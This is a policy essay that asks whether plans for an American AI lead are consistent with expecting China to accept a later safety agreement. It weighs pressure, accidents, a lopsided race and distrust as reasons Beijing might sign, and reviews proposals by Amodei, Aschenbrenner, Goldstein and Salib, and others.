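Most plans for an American lead end in some kind of agreement with China. Yet many who propose such an agreement also say that China is too careless to be trusted to build advanced AI first. They seem to expect a government they consider indifferent to the danger today to accept strict safety terms in a few years.

Whether this is a contradiction depends on what "careless" means. A factory owner who ignores the fire rules may still install sprinklers if his insurer threatens to cancel his policy, though not if he would rather close the factory than buy them. In the same way, Chinese companies could be careless in practice, and Chinese leaders could rank safety below growth, while Beijing remained open to a deal. Only the claim that Beijing would refuse restraint whatever Washington offered contradicts the expectation of a later agreement.

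### What the plans offer Beijing

The coalition in Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* would offer its remaining adversaries a share in the benefits of AI if they stopped competing. They could accept even if they were unconcerned about AI safety.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner proposes offering China a deal once America is clearly going to win the race. He thinks an early treaty is unrealistic because either side could break it and rush to superintelligence, but he expects China to negotiate once it knows it has lost. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. In a reply on the Future of Life Institute's website, Mark Brakel quotes Aschenbrenner's warning that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first".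 Brakel thinks a cooperative strategy would serve America better, partly because AGI may not be controllable.

In its paper on 2028, Anthropic criticises Chinese safety practices but also says that the prospects for productive engagement "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". In its good scenario, the lead gives Washington leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade. These positions only appear to conflict, since Anthropic never says that Beijing would refuse every offer. But it gives no example of a lead making engagement easier.

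A month later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described the coalition in more detail. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines, deny them to adversaries, defend one another and coordinate their safety rules. Countries that were "less naturally aligned" could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would join. One standard is rejecting AI-powered repression.

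Amodei would ask much more of the Party than Aschenbrenner would. Aschenbrenner would leave it to govern China as it liked, while Amodei's coalition would require it to give up a tool that Amodei thinks could secure its rule permanently. This condition is also hard to reconcile with the authoritarian-control premise. If the Party wants AI for repression badly enough to make a Chinese lead one of the world's greatest dangers, access to chips and medicines is unlikely to change its mind. Containing China is therefore more realistic than persuading it to join. Amodei allows for this, saying that the coalition would also put democracies in the best position to contain regimes that stayed committed to repression.

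In the third, more modest step of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. Beijing could coordinate in this way without joining a coalition of democracies.

### How Amodei's view of a deal changed

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that he didn't "see how we could possibly convince them to stop". He thought AI was too valuable and nobody had a way to enforce an agreement. But in a *New York Times* interview in February, he was open to a mutual slowdown that each side could verify. By September, global coordination was one of the three steps in his plan.

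He did not become confident that it would happen. In September he warned that some steps might be much harder than others, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control of frontier AI, reports that he calls higher forms of global agreement "unlikely". His desire for an agreement changed more than his confidence in reaching one. His two reasons for pacing, self-improving AI and the Hugging Face incident, concerned the technology, not anything Beijing had done.

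This is less inconsistent than it looks, because Amodei had told ChinaTalk that both countries would rationally keep pushing "absent very strong evidence of danger". If he thinks this year's incidents are that evidence, he can reasonably expect governments to reconsider. But Xi would have to find the evidence convincing too, and Beijing has so far rejected calls to slow down.

### Four reasons Beijing might join

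Each explanation of why Beijing would sign later makes a different prediction about its behaviour:

| Why Beijing would join | What this requires | What we should expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Washington presses or pays it | Rewards and penalties that outweigh the gains from racing | Concessions that grow with the pressure and fade when it eases |
| An accident frightens it | An accident that alarms Beijing without making it race harder | Stricter Chinese limits after serious incidents, whoever is ahead |
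| It can no longer win | A lead so large that Beijing prefers a deal to sabotage or catching up | More interest in a deal as the gap widens |
| It was distrustful, never indifferent | Terms that bind both sides and that each can check | Answers that depend on the terms more than on the lead |

#### Pressure or payment

If Washington can use pressure or incentives to bring Beijing into an agreement, it doesn't matter what Chinese leaders think about AI risk. The entente offers rely mainly on this reasoning, which holds even if Chinese leaders don't believe in the risk, prioritize it or act on it, as long as Beijing would still respond to an offer.

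The agreement would be hard to sustain once signed. A government that signs only to get chips has a reason to cheat once it has them, so inspectors would have to catch nearly every violation. Advanced chips are among the most valuable things Washington could offer, but they would also speed up Chinese AI, so Washington could offer them safely only if inspectors could see how Chinese companies used them.

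The trade disputes of 2025 give some evidence of how Beijing responds to pressure. The United States and China escalated their restrictions and then negotiated to roll them back, according to CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). By the end of the year, pressure had made Washington cautious too, and the Trump administration was holding back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage for fear of upsetting the truce. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* explains that China had made itself less dependent on the American market and had shown that it would withhold critical minerals and magnets.

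Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) argues that Beijing is concentrating on its long-term position for competing with the United States rather than on breakthroughs with Trump. A government that expects its bargaining position to improve has good reason to wait. This does not show how Beijing would respond to an offer about AI limits, but it gives little support to the idea that pressure will soon make Beijing give in.

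#### A visible accident

An accident might also change Beijing's view of the risk and lead it to join. This would remove the contradiction completely, since Chinese leaders could be indifferent now and frightened later. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, the LessWrong user josefely (2026) describes a scenario in which a verified slowdown begins after a "warning shot", an accident that alarms governments while they can still act.

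The Cold War gives some reason to expect rivals to reach an agreement after a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. But both governments already knew what nuclear weapons could do. Chinese leaders might conclude from an AI accident that AI is hard to control, or that Americans are reckless and China needs stronger AI to defend itself. In the essay on state security, Chen drew mostly the second conclusion from American hacking models.

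After this year's incidents, Chinese officials spoke more openly about loss of control and promised new rules, but did not slow development. The incidents were only a mild test of whether AI dangers would change Beijing's view. Singer thinks that view may change if Chinese companies find dangers in their own models. Those dangers would be harder to blame on foreigners.

The possibility that an accident would persuade Beijing to join an agreement gives America little reason to race first, though. An accident could frighten Beijing whether America was three months or three years ahead, and racing makes a serious accident more likely without ensuring that the first one is survivable. Anyone counting on an accident would do better to prepare the agreement's terms and inspection methods beforehand.

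#### A race China cannot win

The argument that comes closest to justifying an American lead is that Beijing would choose differently if it no longer expected to win. In the two-player game, Beijing holds back only if the chance of American restraint is high enough. The chance required fell from two-thirds to one-third when Beijing expected to lose.

But a growing lead may also make American restraint less likely. Suppose Beijing puts the chance of that restraint at 70% when the countries are close and 30% when America is far ahead. Beijing would then hold back only when the race was close, because America's lead would lower its trust by more than it lowered the threshold. Aschenbrenner's deal has an extreme form of this problem, since he would offer it when America had the least need to keep its promises.

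He does give America a reason to make the offer, which is to avoid a desperate attack by the losing side. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly argues that restraint would benefit the United States by reducing the risk of preventive war. It notes that during the Cold War, Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a war. A country that is far ahead can therefore have a selfish reason to hold back, though it still has to convince its rival that it is doing so.

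History gives little support to the idea that a large lead produces agreement. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it offered to put atomic energy under international control through the Baruch Plan. America would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. The 1963 test ban came while America was well ahead, but it applied equally to both sides and left them free to keep building weapons.

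Chinese officials may also have learned from that period that accepting even reasonable terms from a stronger rival is dangerous. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the superpowers took to coordinate on nuclear weapons after the Cuban crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one remark by an unnamed person.

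#### Distrust all along

Perhaps Beijing was never indifferent and has refused American proposals because it doesn't trust the people making them. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

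Beijing's actions this year fit that explanation fairly well. It accepted a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, which treat both countries alike, and rejected a slowdown plan that included tighter controls on China. An indifferent government might have done the same, because talking commits it to very little. An American offer to limit both countries equally, with inspections, would be a better test.

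Several writers think such an offer could work without much trust. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and brakes that both sides could enforce. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that a deal requires mutual self-interest rather than trust. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, call mutual restraint the rational choice for each country, but in the two-player game this is true only if each has enough confidence in the other or faces a large enough penalty for racing.

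If distrust is the main obstacle, America doesn't need a larger lead before it negotiates. An inspector can count chips in a Chinese data centre just as well whether America is three months or two years ahead. People who say that America can't trust China now but could sign an agreement later have to explain what will have changed. They could answer that inspection methods aren't ready and a lead gives America time to develop them. That is reasonable, but it supports working on inspections now, with Chinese experts if possible.

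### Goldstein and Salib's bargain

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib at first favored a much friendlier approach. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), they argued that recent Chinese advances made international collaboration the rational American response. A month later, in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), they proposed that the two countries jointly back the world's best AI laboratory.

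In their latest proposal, *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that Beijing will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They say Washington should therefore be prepared to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's AI, to encourage a deal that binds both countries. Limiting the chip trade is the obvious way to do this. The subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, describes the exchange.

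Beijing would understandably refuse to stay behind in AI permanently. In June, Amodei wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. A Chinese leader who agreed with him could not safely accept a lasting gap, however much that leader feared losing control of AI.

Even equal limits could leave China worse off. Its best models are about three months behind America's. If both countries halved their speed, China would need six months instead of three to reach today's American level. If both stopped, China would never reach that level.

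A ceiling on capability would work differently from a limit on speed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan in which the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could run training only in audited clusters. Because the slowdown comes late, the country behind can catch up with the leader at a high level of capability. China would not be stuck in second place, but America would have to give up its lead.

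*Agreements Have a Clock* finds that an agreement between equals holds only if a country would need a sufficiently long lead to gain a decisive advantage by breaking it. Computing power keeps growing even while both sides obey a pause, so a secret project could take less time to reach the level of AI capability at which they paused. An agreement that starts out safe may therefore be much less safe by its fifth year.

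#### How the threat could work

In the prisoner's dilemma, where Beijing values racing alone at 5 and joint restraint at 4, joint restraint becomes its better choice if throttling would take away more than 1 point. If the deal kept China in second place and was worth only 2, throttling would have to take away more than 3 points. Fairer terms can therefore reduce how severe the threat has to be, though these numbers are invented.

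The threat also has to depend on whether Beijing signs. If Washington took 2 points from Beijing either way, racing alone would be worth 3 to Beijing and joint restraint 2, so Beijing would still race. Export controls can therefore help produce a deal only if Beijing expects that signing would prevent or lift some of them.

This is a serious difficulty for people who want the controls for their own sake, because Washington can't offer to lift a control it intends to keep permanently. Someone who fears what the Party would do even with safe AI will want to deny it chips whether or not China slows down. Amodei wants Washington to maintain the controls while America paces itself, which may help America keep its lead but leaves Beijing with less to gain from an agreement.

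Whether Washington would carry out the threat is also uncertain. The 2025 truce suggests that it might hesitate if China threatened to withhold minerals, but November's rule on renting chips abroad shows that it will still tighten the controls. The threat of withholding American chips will also lose much of its force if China learns to make enough of its own, so Washington may do better to bargain soon than to wait for a larger lead.

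Thorbecke objects to this kind of bargaining. She wants to keep safety talks separate from the economic contest and says that existential risks "can't become bargaining chips". Her advice works well for smaller agreements, since each country can warn the other about a runaway model regardless of their trade terms. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, likewise think the two countries have plenty to discuss even though neither is ready to slow down. But it would be hard to keep a deal on the pace of AI separate from trade, because computer chips are central to both.

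### Wanting cooperation and containment together

Chinese critics such as Xiang Ligang accuse Amodei of wanting both to contain China and to have its cooperation. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

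People outside China have raised a similar worry. In a 2026 letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci wrote that Amodei's arguments for export controls might be sound, but that putting them first gave up political room for manoeuvre in return for material leverage. He cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. He admitted that the study was about the public, not the leaders who would negotiate.

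Defenders of leverage reply that a country with nothing to offer or withhold can't expect much from a negotiation. Governments also cooperate with rivals they are trying to contain, as Washington did when it agreed with the Soviet Union to limit missiles. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (2026), Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Moscow, similarly argues for a middle course between complete containment and complete cooperation.

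The reply shows that wanting both pressure and an agreement is not a contradiction. It is a weaker defence of Amodei's combination of the two, because he intends his measures to widen America's lead for years. Beijing could accept temporary pressure that ended with a fair agreement, but it has much less reason to accept an agreement that helps make the pressure permanent.

A coalition that excludes China would also find it hard to inspect Chinese AI. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) argues that verification requires access to the places where the risks are, not just to trusted partners. He notes that the main nuclear treaty and its inspection system included rivals as well as friends. Ryan acknowledges that rivals don't always agree on inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system for verifying the ban on biological weapons after a decade of work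 on it.

America could also restrain itself before asking China to do the same. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with American regulation and later expanding it into an international agreement. Slowing American development would also slow China somewhat by leaving it less to copy or steal. It would address one of the Chinese complaints as well, since binding limits on American companies would be better evidence of sincerity than an essay. China might keep going anyway, but America could limit its losses by making the rules easy to reverse.

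### Which versions are consistent

Aschenbrenner's plan is consistent because he expects Beijing to sign once it has lost, whether or not it cares about safety. It is doubtful, though, that China would wait quietly until then and then believe an American promise. Anthropic's version is also consistent if Chinese companies are careless but their government responds to leverage. Goldstein and Salib's proposal is the easiest to reconcile with what Beijing says it wants, because it rejects permanent second place for China from the start.

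Amodei's September plan is also logically consistent, but it calls for Beijing to cooperate and gives it few reasons to. His June coalition is harder to defend as an offer to China. It makes sense only if the Party is both so attached to AI-powered repression that its lead in AI would endanger the world and willing to give up that repression in return for membership.

Advocates of racing can't consistently argue both that nothing would persuade China to slow down and that America should race so that it can negotiate from a position of strength later. If the right mixture of pressure, reward and inspection would persuade China, they have to explain why Washington shouldn't make the offer now. A larger lead might get America better terms, but the improvement would have to justify the extra danger from American systems in the meantime.
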